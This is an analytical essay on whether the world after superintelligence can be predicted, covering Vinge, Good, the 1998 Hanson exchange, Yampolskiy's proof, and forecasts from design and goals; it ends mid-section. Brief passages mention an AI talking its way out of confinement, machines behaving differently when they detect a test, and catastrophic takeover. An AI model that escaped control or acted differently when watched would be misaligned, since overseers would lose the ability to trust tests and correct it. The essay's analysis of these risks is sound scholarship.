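# Predictability of the World after Superintelligence and the Singularity Horizon

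## Where the idea of a singularity horizon comes from

The technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point at which technology produces minds greater than human ones and the pace of change escapes human control. Many people who write about it also claim that nobody living before the turning point can tell what the world will be like after it. The singularity horizon is this supposed limit of foresight. It coincides with the arrival of superintelligence, meaning a mind, or a system of minds, that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive task. Whether and when superintelligence will arrive are separate questions from what anyone could know about the world after it does.

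### From von Neumann to Good

The term "singularity" comes from Stanislaw Ulam's memorial article for his friend John von Neumann, written for the American Mathematical Society. Von Neumann, a Hungarian-American mathematician who did founding work on game theory and computing, had died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form.

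That single sentence is the only evidence that von Neumann had a theory of the singularity, and it is weak evidence. Ulam gives no argument for it and does not make clear whether he or von Neumann chose the word. In a letter to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer about a first draft, Ulam (1957) explained that he had written it in haste to meet a deadline. The sentence is also about human life changing past recognition, which is not quite the same as nobody being able to foresee the change.

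Still, both men were mathematicians, and "essential singularity" is a technical term for one of several kinds of singularity that a function of a complex variable can have at a single point. At a pole, such as 1/z at z = 0, the function's size grows without bound. The function e^(1/z) has an essential singularity at zero. It grows without bound as z approaches zero through the positive numbers and shrinks to zero as z approaches through the negative ones. In any neighbourhood of zero, however small, it takes every value except zero infinitely often, so it has no limit at zero, not even infinity.

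On the next page Ulam writes that von Neumann's knowledge of history shaped his forecasts by "a sort of analytic continuation", the technique of extending a function from a region where one knows it into a wider one. Ulam does not connect the two remarks, but side by side they make a fair picture of the later idea: forecasters continue the known past, and there is a point that no continuation reaches. (Von Neumann's own continuations had a mixed record. Ulam thought most of his guesses about the approach and course of the Second World War "amazingly correct", and his fear of another calamity straight after it wrong.)

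The British statistician I. J. Good supplied a mechanism. In a 1965 paper, which grew out of talks he gave in 1962 and 1963 (according to his note in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, causing a rapid rise in machine ability that Good called an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

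Researchers still use Good's mechanism, although the date he predicted has passed. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* describes three feedback loops where Good described one: AI systems improve AI software, improve chip technology, and produce more chips. The software loop is likely to start first and run fastest, because training a new model takes less time than building a chip factory. Both versions of the argument concern how capable machines become and how soon, and neither includes the claim that the outcome is unknowable.

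### Vinge's argument

Vernor Vinge, who taught in the mathematics department at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, added that claim. By his own account, in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, reasoning that once the creative impetus no longer came from humans, the results would be "in some sense unknowable". Part of his worry was about fiction. In a short piece for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, he complained that the prospect made realistic stories about an interstellar future impossible. He thought a writer who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war to hold progress back enough for the world to stay intelligible.

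The full argument came ten years later, in a paper for a NASA symposium. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. Technology will soon create entities with greater than human intelligence. They might be computers, large networks together with their users, humans joined closely to machines, or biologically improved humans.
2. When such entities drive progress, progress will be much faster.
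3. That progress will include the creation of still more intelligent entities, at still shorter intervals.
4. The world will then be as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals.
5. This is a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

Vinge said he would be surprised if the first step happened before 2005 or after 2030, which is about four years away.

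The middle of the argument relies mostly on an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt and sometimes invent, but often no faster than natural selection, which tests each variation in the real world and keeps what survives. Humans can ask "what if?" and drop bad ideas before acting on them, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that run such simulations much faster than we do would open a similar gap between themselves and us.

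The argument so far is about speed and scale, and neither makes an outcome unknowable. A chemical explosion is very fast, yet chemists can predict a good deal about it. Later in the essay, Vinge draws a distinction that supplies the missing step. He uses "weak superhumanity" to describe a mind like ours that runs faster. His example is a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers and, over years of subjective time, would find a way to talk himself out. An emulation is a software copy of a particular human brain that behaves as the person would, and it would be weakly superhuman if it ran fast enough. Such a mind could do many things that slower people would fail to anticipate, but its thoughts would all be human thoughts.

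"Strong superhumanity" is a difference in the kind of mind. Vinge asks the reader to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubts that a thousand years of dog life would produce any human insight. If superhuman minds differ from ours as ours differ from dogs', human models of the world will fail for a reason unrelated to pace. This argument is the real support for step 5, but it is another analogy. Vinge acknowledged this when he wrote, of what happens a month or two after the event, "I have only analogies to point to".

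He also made some predictions about what lay beyond the wall. He expected strongly superhuman minds to communicate at bandwidths far above speech, and to copy and merge pieces of themselves. He thought a world of such minds would still have niches for automation of roughly human ability. Step 3 is itself a prediction that superhuman minds will choose to build better minds. If nobody could predict anything about what they would do, the argument would lose that premise.

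Vinge also argued in the essay that competition would defeat any ban, because each advance brings economic, military and even artistic advantages, and a ban merely ensures that somebody else gets them first. He thought human rivalry would also favour unrestrained machines over machines with strict safety rules. A world shaped by such competition contains many powers that have to watch one another. The opposite case is a singleton, a single decision-making power at the highest level with no effective rival, such as a world government or one superintelligence. The two cases call for different forecasts because a singleton faces no pressure from rivals.

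### The horizon and the singularity

The metaphor mixes two parts of a black hole, the event horizon and the singularity. The event horizon is the boundary of the region from which not even light can escape, so an outside observer receives no signal from within. The singularity lies deeper inside, where the equations of general relativity give infinite density. Physicists generally take that infinity as a sign that the theory fails there and that a quantum theory is needed. In the *Omni* piece, Vinge compared the coming transition to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole" and called it impenetrable, though in a black hole the horizon is what prevents outside observers from seeing in.

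Vinge used "singularity" to mean partly a limit on prediction and partly the failure of a model. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson collected comments on the idea from a dozen or so writers and researchers, and Vinge replied that a "prediction horizon" was part of what he had wanted to convey. He had taken the word "singularity" from general relativity, which took it from mathematics, for the idea of "a place where a smooth simple model fails" and a more complicated one has to replace it. In a later talk, Vinge (2005) again drew on both fields, taking the loss of some regularity from mathematics and, from physics, a place where the rules profoundly change and what lies beyond is "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before".

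He did not mean that anything becomes infinite, and he told one of the 1998 commentators that the suggestion of infinity was probably the label's greatest weakness. A mathematical singularity does not have to involve infinity. The absolute value of x, for example, is finite everywhere, but its graph has a sharp corner at zero, where the slope jumps from −1 to +1. Someone who knew only the part of the graph left of zero would extend the falling line and get every value on the right wrong. The rule that worked up to zero no longer works beyond it, but a slightly longer rule covers both sides.

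The two halves of the metaphor have different implications for prediction. If the future lies behind an event horizon, better theories will not help, because the information never reaches us. If a model has merely broken down, someone may find a better one, and parts of the old one may survive. "Less knowable" describes a difference of degree, and by 1998 Vinge himself was also defending a milder version of his claim. Even with a real black hole, an outside observer can still measure its mass, electric charge and spin.

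### Three ideas with one name

By the 2000s, "the singularity" covered several theses, and people often used evidence for one to argue for another. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI whose work the Machine Intelligence Research Institute supported, separated them in *Three Major Singularity Schools* (2007), giving each school a modest core claim and a strong one.

- Accelerating change. The core claim is that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. The strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, and that one can therefore date new technologies, AI included, with fair precision. The inventor Ray Kurzweil is an advocate.
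- Intelligence explosion. The core claim is Good's: intelligence produces technology, so technology that improves intelligence closes a loop. The strong claim is that each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and that ability surges to superintelligence before it meets physical limits. Yudkowsky counts himself here.
- Event horizon. The core claim is that minds smarter than ours will make a future different in kind, weirder than most science fiction. The strong claim is that to know what such a mind would do, you would have to be at least as smart yourself, so that the future after its arrival is absolutely unpredictable. Yudkowsky names Vinge as the advocate.

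Yudkowsky observes that the three core claims support one another, but the strong claims tend to contradict one another. For example, someone might describe the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. That person contradicts the strong event horizon claim by forecasting at all, and the strong intelligence explosion claim by assuming that progress continues at its old pace.

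Von Neumann's remark, as Ulam reports it, is closest to the accelerating change thesis. Vinge recognized the difference, saying in 2001 that he saw the creation of something smarter than human as the fundamental cause, whereas von Neumann had spoken of progress in general. Only the event horizon thesis is about what people can know. It could be false even if the other two theses were true, because machines might improve themselves explosively and still produce a world whose main features someone could have predicted.

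In December 2026, AI is "beginning to operate at the frontier of human science, sometimes autonomously", as Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, puts it in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026). It is not yet superintelligent in the sense above. Sam Altman, who runs Anthropic's rival OpenAI, had gone further in June 2025, writing in *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025): "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started."

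"Takeoff" is the passage to superintelligence. Vinge called it hard if it takes perhaps less than 100 hours and soft if it takes years, in which case even its beginning and end are open to dispute. Altman clearly has a soft takeoff in mind, and he uses "event horizon" differently from Vinge, to mean a point of no return. He goes on to forecast the 2030s in some detail (abundant intelligence and energy, people who still love their families and swim in lakes) and describes the whole course as "one smooth curve", so he is using the term for accelerating change. He is also inconsistent about when the singularity happens. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) reports that he announced its arrival in July 2026, but in a podcast of 6 December he said it was still about to happen. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that in the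 podcast he came much closer to Vinge's worry, wanting governments to limit how far machine intelligence may outrun people so that "we can still understand and make good predictions about the future".

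## What "unpredictable" can mean

Calling the world after superintelligence unpredictable can mean either of two things. The strong claim is that nobody can know anything useful about that world. The weak claim is that it is qualitatively harder to understand than past futures were, though not wholly unknowable. Vinge has made both claims, using the word "unknowable" on the 1982 panel and "less knowable" in his 2005 talk.

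A single useful, well-founded forecast refutes the strong claim, but even a dozen would not refute the weak one, because it only compares this future with earlier ones. A critic who produces a forecast and a defender who answers that the world will be very strange can therefore both be right.

LessWrong's *Event Horizon Thesis* also gives the argument that predicting a superintelligence would take an equally smart mind. This shows at most that you cannot always predict one. People tend to take it to mean that you never can, a much stronger claim that, as the entry notes, the argument does not support.

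### The 1998 exchange

A discussion that Hanson organized in September 1998 separated the two claims. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson wrote that conversations about the singularity ranged so widely that nobody examined any one point for long. He therefore invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version of the concept, and 13 did. I. J. Good was invited but did not comment. Vinge replied to each commenter, and anyone could then join two weeks of open discussion on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology.

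Vinge found it odd that the commenters mostly attacked the claim of unknowability and didn't dispute that a mind equal to a human one could be built. Critics in earlier conversations had mostly doubted that anyone could build one. The commenters were not a representative sample, but they were good people to ask what anyone could know if superintelligence arrived.

In a comment reprinted in *The Transhumanist Reader* (More and Vita-More 2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom separated three ideas associated with the singularity, much as Yudkowsky's three schools later would: Verticality (extremely fast technological development), Superintelligence (the creation of superintelligence) and Unpredictability (a point beyond which we can predict nothing, except perhaps what we can deduce directly from physics). Vinge seemed to believe in all three, but Bostrom was "not at all sure" that Unpredictability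 would hold even if the other two did. He pointed out that Unpredictability means both that we know little about the later world and that nobody could find out more. Anyone convinced of this, he added, would have no reason to try to steer the future. He thought we might be able to predict some things from physics, economics and the values of whoever builds the first superintelligence.

Bostrom (1997), in *Re: Black Goo*, objected to defining the singularity as the point past which prediction becomes meaningless. Under that definition, whether a singularity happens depends on the observer and the moment. If Bostrom found one meaningful prediction about the later world, there would be no singularity for him, even if machines were improving explosively. He suggested calling the limit of meaningful prediction "the horizon" and keeping "singularity" for the explosive change.

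In his comment, Alexander Chislenko, who wrote about AI and the future of society, also treated predictability as relative to the observer. A prediction is always some observer's estimate of certain quantities a certain time ahead. Most people have no working model of how technology and society develop together, so for them, Chislenko wrote, the singularity has already arrived. Research groups with better models will be able to predict further ahead. He preferred the name "Concept Horizon", because a horizon implies an observer and moves as the observer does.

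Hanson argued that groups already understand things that none of their members understands alone. If he is right, showing that the cleverest living person cannot foresee the world after superintelligence is not enough to establish the strong claim. The claim also requires that no group of humans could foresee that world, even with any theory or instrument that people might develop before superintelligence arrives. Hanson thought this implausible because of what groups can already do.

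Michael Nielsen, a physicist who worked on quantum computing, considered an event predictable to some degree if we can justify giving some outcomes a higher probability than others. He didn't require certainty because few events are as certain as tomorrow's sunrise. Nobody could be certain who would win the 1996 American presidential election, for example, but the evidence beforehand justified giving Bill Clinton a very high probability of beating Bob Dole. By this standard, Nielsen found it "ridiculous" to claim that we can make no useful predictions about a world dominated by AI. But he expected such predictions to be much less reliable than before, and he was unsure how much anyone could say about social, political and economic institutions.

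Nielsen's test needs revising, because whether outcomes are equally probable depends on how one divides them up. Someone who knows nothing might give human survival and human extinction a probability of one half each. If the same person splits survival into seven varieties and treats all eight outcomes as equally likely, the probability of extinction drops to one eighth, though the person has learned nothing. Unequal probabilities are a sign of predictability only if there is a reason for them. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) gives a more careful version, in which there is a degree of predictability wherever we have some basis for giving different futures different probabilities, or for criticizing some sets of probabilities as less reasonable than others.

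Hanson's own comment replaced Vinge's wall with "a fog of possibilities, as usual". In fog, unlike behind a wall, the view worsens gradually, and large objects are visible at distances where small ones are not. Hanson granted that new kinds of mind might thicken the fog somewhat, so his picture is compatible with a modest form of the weak claim. He also pointed out that Vinge was inconsistent, because Vinge admitted that he liked to think about what things would be like after the singularity.

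Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher on future technology, complained that too many discussions close with the remark that we cannot predict anything about the world after the singularity. He said this ends inquiry much as "It is the Will of God" does for believers. Both Hanson and the science fiction writer Damien Broderick quoted his complaint. The strong claim could end inquiry and still be true, but people who accept it stop looking for forecasts that might refute it, so the lack of such forecasts is poor evidence in its favour.

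Yudkowsky, as a teenager, came closest to defending the strong claim. His answer to what life would be like after the singularity was "Mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question. He argued that our expectations rest ultimately on evolution, large-scale physics and the game theory of mortals, and that none of these would survive. Yet he also forecast that superintelligences would turn ordinary matter into computing elements.

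### Vinge's reply

Vinge reduced his position to two points: that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that its existence would yield forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. This is the weak claim, and Vinge told Hanson that he still found "this mild form" very credible.

Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's claim that a creature with a human level of cognition could understand higher levels at least in a general way. His intuition still favoured the strong form of unpredictability, but over the previous five or ten years he had come to find a more level-headed view increasingly plausible. He could picture a superhuman whose self-aware part was no deeper than a human's and made decisions based on an enormous amount of unconscious work. From outside, it would resemble a person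 with extraordinarily good intuition. Vinge thought this "fairly imaginable" because the self-aware part of a human is probably also a very small part of what goes on in the mind.

Hanson had asked Vinge to rebuke the fans who scolded others for analysing the world after the singularity. Vinge answered that he enjoyed such speculation himself, and that if the takeoff is soft, speculating is "a matter of life and death". That answer makes sense only if speculation can produce useful knowledge, which the strong claim denies.

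On 7 September, Hanson (1998) wrote in *Clarifying Timing Claims* that he was mostly satisfied. He said that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", though Vinge still liked the word for some reason, and that it was hard to object much to "qualitatively less understandable". This reading was a little generous, given what Vinge had said about his intuition. But it is hard to argue with an intuition that has no decisive argument behind it, and Hanson moved the dispute to timing. He suggested that most thoughtful people would accept that our descendants might be very hard to envision after a billion years of improving their technology. Vinge expected a comparable change within a few years of the first superhuman AI, and Hanson wanted an analysis that justified the speed. In Hanson's view, the world after superintelligence is hard to foresee for the same reasons as any remote future, and Vinge's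 idea is radical only in how soon that future might come.

Later in the discussion Hanson gave up, concluding that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean little more than that big changes will come when we get superhumans. The weak claim risks becoming that bland, but it has more content if "harder in kind" means that some of our concepts will stop applying. For example, demographers today know what they are counting even when they are wrong about birth rates. But if minds can copy themselves and merge, as Vinge expected, there may be no definite number of people to forecast for a century after superintelligence. Better data on birth rates would not help with that problem, though it would still be possible to forecast other quantities, such as the population's total energy use.

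### Kinds of forecast

A forecaster can know the broad outline of something without knowing the details. An insurer can estimate quite accurately how many of 100,000 eighty-year-olds will die within a year, without knowing which ones. Distant events can also be easier to predict than near ones. Bostrom gives the example of a traveller whose location is very uncertain after one hour but predictable after five, when she will have reached her destination. The insurer's estimate works because individual deaths average out, and the traveller's arrival is predictable because many routes lead to the same town. When outcomes neither average out nor converge, the outline can be as hard to predict as the details. For example, if everything after superintelligence depends on which of two rival projects finishes a week earlier, a forecaster would have to predict the winner to describe even the broad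 outline of the following century.

Predicting a state of the world is different from imagining what it is like to live in it. In his 1998 comment, Bostrom imagined a universe that its rulers have arranged to contain as much pleasure as possible. We might predict this and still have no idea how such bliss would feel. (We might also be unable to work out which physical structures would produce the most pleasure, which is a third kind of ignorance.) He allowed that posthumans could in this sense be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish, but he did not think this would stop us from predicting much of their behaviour. Conversely, as Nielsen noted, understanding something does not guarantee that you can predict it. Physicists understand the mechanics of a tumbling die but cannot predict how it will land. Vinge's refined claim was about understanding, so one can accept it and still make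 forecasts.

Many forecasts about the later world are conditional. They have the form "if A holds, then B" and leave open whether A holds. For example, Bostrom's remark that competing superintelligences would behave in some economically rational ways applies only if there are several independent powers, and he suspected that there might not be. Another example is his Technological Completion Conjecture: if scientific and technological development does not effectively cease, then people or their successors will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Someone can accept this conjecture and still expect development to cease. Even if development continues, we would not know from the conjecture whether or how anyone will use the capabilities.

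A conditional forecast has consequences for the actual world even when the probability of its condition is unknown. Suppose that B has a probability of 90% if A holds. Then the probability that A happens without B is 10% of the probability of A, so it cannot exceed 10%. But the forecast alone does not determine the probability of B. If A has a probability of 50% and we know nothing about what happens without it, the probability of B could be anything from 45% to 95%. If we know nothing about A either, the probability of B could be anything from 0% to 100%. A conditional forecast is therefore most useful when people can find out whether A holds or influence whether it does.

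Mitchell Porter, another of the thirteen, proposed organizing such forecasts by listing the assumptions on which scenarios differ, making each one an axis, and examining every combination, including those nobody has written about. Vinge liked the idea and remarked that a science fiction writer would find stories in almost every combination.

### Measuring what a forecaster knows

Ruling out some outcomes is much easier than picking the right one, and Bostrom counts excluding even a single scenario as a degree of predictability. A small version of Porter's matrix can show how much we learn from such an exclusion. It combines three yes-or-no questions about the world a century after superintelligence: whether there is a singleton, whether biological humans survive, and whether any of today's states still exist. The answers give eight possible worlds. For illustration, we can assume that someone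 with no relevant knowledge should treat all eight as equally likely.

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a forecast by the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The logarithmic rule takes the logarithm of that probability to base 2, so a perfect forecast scores 0 and all others score less. The unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The ignorant forecaster gives each world a probability of 1/8 and scores −3 whatever happens. Suppose a second forecaster has a sound argument that there will be no singleton. This forecaster can rule out four worlds, give each of the other four a probability of 1/4, and score −2.

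| Forecast | Probability given to the actual outcome | Score in bits | Gain over ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight worlds equally likely | 0.125 | −3 | 0 |
| Half the worlds excluded, correctly | 0.25 | −2 | +1 |
| 90% on one half, and that half is right | 0.225 | −2.15 | +0.85 |
| 90% on one half, and that half is wrong | 0.025 | −5.32 | −2.32 |
| Certainty about the right world | 1 | 0 | +3 |

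The second forecaster cannot say which of the four remaining worlds will come about, whether humans will survive, or what will happen to states. But a gain of one bit is still some predictability, so the strong claim is false for this question if the argument against a singleton is sound. The forecast can't be scored until the outcome is known, so for now we can judge it only by the quality of the argument.

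The rule also penalises false confidence. A forecaster who gives zero probability to the world that then happens scores minus infinity. Putting 90% on one half of the possibilities is safer, but it beats putting 50% on each half, on average, only if forecasters who do this choose the right half at least 73% of the time. Late in the 1998 discussion, Porter announced that he had discovered what would really happen at the singularity by listing the possibilities and flipping a coin. If he had put 90% on whatever the coin favoured, he would have scored worse on average than someone who gave the possibilities equal probability.

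Bits do not measure usefulness, because a tenth of a bit about human survival could matter more than a whole bit on a question that affects nobody's decisions. Sandberg's survey of mathematical models of the singularity, also in *The Transhumanist Reader*, found many models of growth but few of predictability. This did not surprise him, since experts are usually weak at long-term forecasting even without a singularity. So there is no established estimate of how many bits a forecaster should expect to gain.

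A defender of Vinge might object that the real outcome will probably not be on anybody's list. The three questions are exhaustive only if their terms still apply, and after enough copying and merging it may be unclear whether a world contains one power or many. The forecasters can allow for this by reserving, say, 20% for worlds that the list doesn't describe. The ignorant forecaster then gives each listed world 10%, and the forecaster who has excluded half of them gives each remaining world 20%. The gain is still one bit if the outcome is on the list and zero if it is not, so the expected gain is 0.8 bits. The stranger someone expects the later world to be, the more they should reserve and the less they can expect to gain, but the expected gain is zero only if they are certain that the list doesn't describe the outcome.

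## Whether a lesser mind can predict a greater one

Most people who doubt that anyone can forecast the world after superintelligence argue that minds better than ours will make the decisions that shape it, and that a lesser mind cannot predict a greater one. If that were always true, the strong claim would follow.

### A proof by contradiction

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, turned the thought into a proof. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, defines unpredictability as our inability to "precisely and consistently predict" the specific actions that an intelligent system will take to achieve its objectives, even if we know what the objectives are. With every step written out, the proof goes like this:

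1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. Then that person can make the same decisions as the superintelligence.
3. Anyone who can make the same decisions as the superintelligence is as smart as it is.
4. By definition, a superintelligence is smarter than any person.
5. This is a contradiction, so no person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.

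Step 2 holds only if the prediction comes in time to act on it. If you know what a chess champion would play in your position, you can play the same move, but you have to know it before your time runs out. Someone who spends ten years working out a single decision that a superintelligence will make in 2060 has predicted that decision, but still couldn't stand in for the superintelligence for an afternoon.

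Step 2 also ignores tools. Anyone with a laptop can predict a chess program's moves exactly by running a second copy of the program from the same position, with the same settings and the same random numbers. This doesn't make the person any better at chess. Yampolskiy could answer that the person and the laptop together play as well as the program, which is true. But then the proof shows only that exact prediction needs something as capable as the superintelligence somewhere in the process. People who had a copy to experiment on might learn a great deal about it. (Before the first superintelligence exists, of course, nobody has a copy.)

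Step 3 holds only if the person can match all, or nearly all, of the decisions. Suppose a club player can guess nine out of ten of a champion's moves. If the misses are independent, the chance of guessing forty moves in a row is 0.9^40, or about 1.5%. A club player who relied on these guesses would go wrong in almost every game, and so would still play at club level. Yet someone who can predict 90% of another person's decisions knows a lot about that person.

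The proof rules out exact and complete prediction of actions, and Yampolskiy doesn't claim much more for it. He writes that better-than-random statistical prediction remains possible, though unpredictability limits its accuracy. He himself ends by predicting that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on the same intermediate goals, which amount to a single drive to become the most intelligent agent possible.

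He also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that the surprise an agent causes is proportional to the gap in intelligence between it and its predictor. This can't be right in general. An adult who knows noughts and crosses can often predict a perfect player's next move, because only one move avoids losing, but has little idea what a four-year-old will do. Greater ability makes an agent harder to predict only where the predictor can't find the best action. Even a machine less competent than us overall might surprise us if it searched for strategies where humans have difficulty looking, according to an observation Yampolskiy quotes from Arbital, a reference site on AI alignment.

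### Goldfish and insects

Vinge made the comparison with animals, and in 1998 Hanson summarized it as the claim that humans are to posthumans as goldfish are to us, "permanently clueless". The strong claim follows from this comparison only if minds lie on a single scale of intelligence, a mind far enough down the scale understands nothing about one far above it, and superintelligence will be as far above us as we are above goldfish.

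Hanson rejected the idea of a single scale of intelligence. He argued that goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they seem incapable of abstract thought. Theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express a wide range of claims and eventually compute a huge range of results, and far more restricted ones. Humans became general in this sense when they acquired general language. On this view, whether one mind can understand the general nature of another depends on whether it can think abstractly and how much it knows about minds. Hanson thought that even some very stupid computer systems could understand most things if people explained those things in enough detail.

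The single scale also fits existing machines poorly. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* discusses Kurzweil's version, which ranks narrow AI below humans only because it can do so few jobs, although by Kurzweil's own description such a system does its particular job at human level or better. When a mind can be ahead of ours in one respect and behind in another, describing it as "far above us" does not establish which of its actions we can follow.

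Vinge had no decisive answer to Hanson's view, but his intuition was still against it. His paraphrase of that view allowed that the understanding might come only "slowly". He listed several reasons for his intuition, then apologized that some depended on assumptions about what superhumans would be like, particularly analogies with distributed computer systems. Hanson granted that more advanced technologies might allow styles of cognition radically different from ours.

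The word "slowly" got too little attention. Even if humans could in principle understand any mind, a forecaster has limited time. A superintelligence might explain itself to us once it exists, but until then people must develop the necessary concepts unaided. Hanson thought they could, and pointed to how much researchers had learned about quantum computers after a few years of serious work. Quantum computers are an easier case, because researchers had specified what one was before they studied what it could do, and nobody has yet specified a superintelligence.

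Hal Finney (1998), a programmer who took part in the mailing-list discussion, questioned whether animals really are clueless about humans. He proposed asking whether an insect's model of the world works as well for humans as for everything else in it, since insects probably have no understanding in our sense and it is unfair to ask whether they understand us. Often the model does work as well. A butterfly's instincts sort the world into flowers, threats and so on, and it avoids large animals, including people, some of whom would try to catch it. Lice, fleas and cockroaches thrive around people. Finney concluded by analogy that we might predict some aspects of posthuman behaviour at our own level of detail without understanding posthuman thought.

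This is a good answer to the claim that a lesser mind can predict nothing, but it is less reassuring than it sounds. Insects' models were shaped by natural selection over a very long time, as insects with worse models died out, whereas humans would have to predict the first superintelligence without any such trial and error. Insects' models also leave out the human decisions that matter most to insects. A butterfly can dodge a hand, for example, but it cannot anticipate a farmer's plan to plough up the meadow.

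### Predicting the winner without the moves

Chess provides a clear example of a lesser mind predicting a greater one. Stockfish is a free chess program that plays far better than any human. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses it to separate two kinds of prediction. A person playing Stockfish can't predict its next move but can easily predict that it will win. Vingean uncertainty is being unable to predict a more capable agent's actions while still being able to predict that it will reach its goal.

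The logarithmic score can measure how much better an observer predicts the result of a chess game than its moves. Suppose an observer can always narrow Stockfish's next move down to four equally likely candidates, and gives Stockfish a 99.9% chance of beating a club player. If Stockfish wins in forty moves, the observer scores −2 bits on each of its moves, or −80 bits in total, and about −0.0014 bits on the result.

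You can know who will win a chess game without knowing the moves, even though the moves fully determine the result. The rules are public, but nobody, including Stockfish, can see all their consequences, and a stronger player sees more of them. So if Stockfish gives up a queen for no visible reason, you conclude that you have missed something and remain just as sure that it will win, whereas you would conclude that a beginner who did the same had blundered.

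The forecast that Stockfish will win depends on knowing two things. The first is Stockfish's goal. If a programmer reversed the way it evaluates positions, so that it tried to lose, its play would be just as skilful and baffling, but the right forecast would be that it loses. The second is that Stockfish is competent enough for the task it faces. It is unlikely to beat another copy of itself, and no player can win with only a king left. A superintelligence would by definition outclass humans at nearly everything, but that doesn't guarantee that it would beat another superintelligence or succeed at something impossible.

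Vinge had reasoned the same way. In his reply to Nielsen, he recalled suggesting that after the singularity, people might attain any goal they could state and whose success they could objectively measure. He agreed that Nielsen had found clear goals that would remain unattainable. Both men could make these claims without knowing how anyone would attain the other goals.

A more serious limit of Vingean uncertainty is that we may be able to predict only the outcome the agent is aiming for. You can be sure that Stockfish will win without knowing how long the game will last or how many pawns will be left. What happens to people after superintelligence may be similarly hard to predict. If a superintelligence's only goal is to calculate digits of π, we can predict that it will calculate a great many, but to predict what happens to humans we need to know its methods, which we are bad at predicting.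 We can predict more about what happens to people if the agent's goal is about them. According to LessWrong, such forecasts are typical of work on "Friendly AI", the project of building a superintelligence with goals that are good for us.

### Knowing the goal from its origin

Chess players know Stockfish's goal because its programmers designed it to win at chess. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* proposes three ways to predict a superintelligence's goals. If its designers can give it a goal that it will stably pursue, we can predict that it will pursue it. If it is derived from a human mind, as an emulation would be, it may inherit that person's motives. And even if we know nothing about its final goals, we can look for intermediate goals that would serve almost any final goal.

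Predicting from design could let us forecast an agent's behavior before it exists, just by knowing who will build it and what they want. Yampolskiy quotes a related suggestion by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff that we may be able to choose among consequences by choosing among designs, even without knowing a smarter agent's exact actions. In 1998 Bostrom was quite confident that a superintelligence would have its creators' values unless somebody made a serious mistake. By 2014 he took the possibility of such a mistake much more seriously, arguing that there was reason to fear catastrophe as the default outcome.

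Part of the problem is that developers train current AI systems on examples and feedback, rather than writing in goals line by line as a chess programmer can. They then run tests to find out how the systems behave, which can produce useful statistical forecasts. For example, if an older model broke a rule in 36% of test scenarios and a new one breaks it in 3%, that twelvefold difference is worth knowing, even though nobody could have named the scenarios in advance.

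However, a rate measured in tests carries over to ordinary use only if the model behaves the same way when it detects no test. This problem doesn't arise with Stockfish, which plays a given position the same way whether or not the game counts. The same problem weakens the case for predicting a superintelligence by experimenting on a copy. The copy would have to be unable to distinguish the experiment from real use, and a more capable system would presumably be better at detecting the difference.

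A trained system may also have no single goal to discover. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that scenarios of dangerous superintelligence usually feature an agent with one overriding goal, while the texts used in training express a great diversity of human perspectives and values. It argues that this pluralism helps an intelligence stay adaptive and balanced in an unpredictable world, so a superintelligence would have no reason to get rid of it. The training texts do express many values, but a model can learn to represent them without caring about them all. If the system does end up with many goals, predicting its behavior requires knowing both what they are and which ones take priority when they conflict.

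Some writers are less pessimistic about the design route. The philosopher Christian Tarsney wrote in 2025 that it was unclear whether reliably removing undesirable tendencies from AI agents would be hard. He cited work by Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini arguing that agents built on language models are easier to align than agents trained only by reward.

Inheritance avoids the need to specify a goal, because the goal comes with the mind. Bostrom himself warned that copying or later enhancement could easily corrupt it. Even with a perfect copy, a forecaster would know the person's motives only from an ordinary life. Most of us couldn't say what our closest friend would do with control of a planet and no prospect of dying. Vinge could imagine himself living for a thousand years, or even ten thousand, but he thought that to live for a million or a billion he would have to become "something much,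 much greater". If he was right, knowledge of the original person becomes less useful the longer the emulation lives and the more it changes itself.

### Goals that serve almost any purpose

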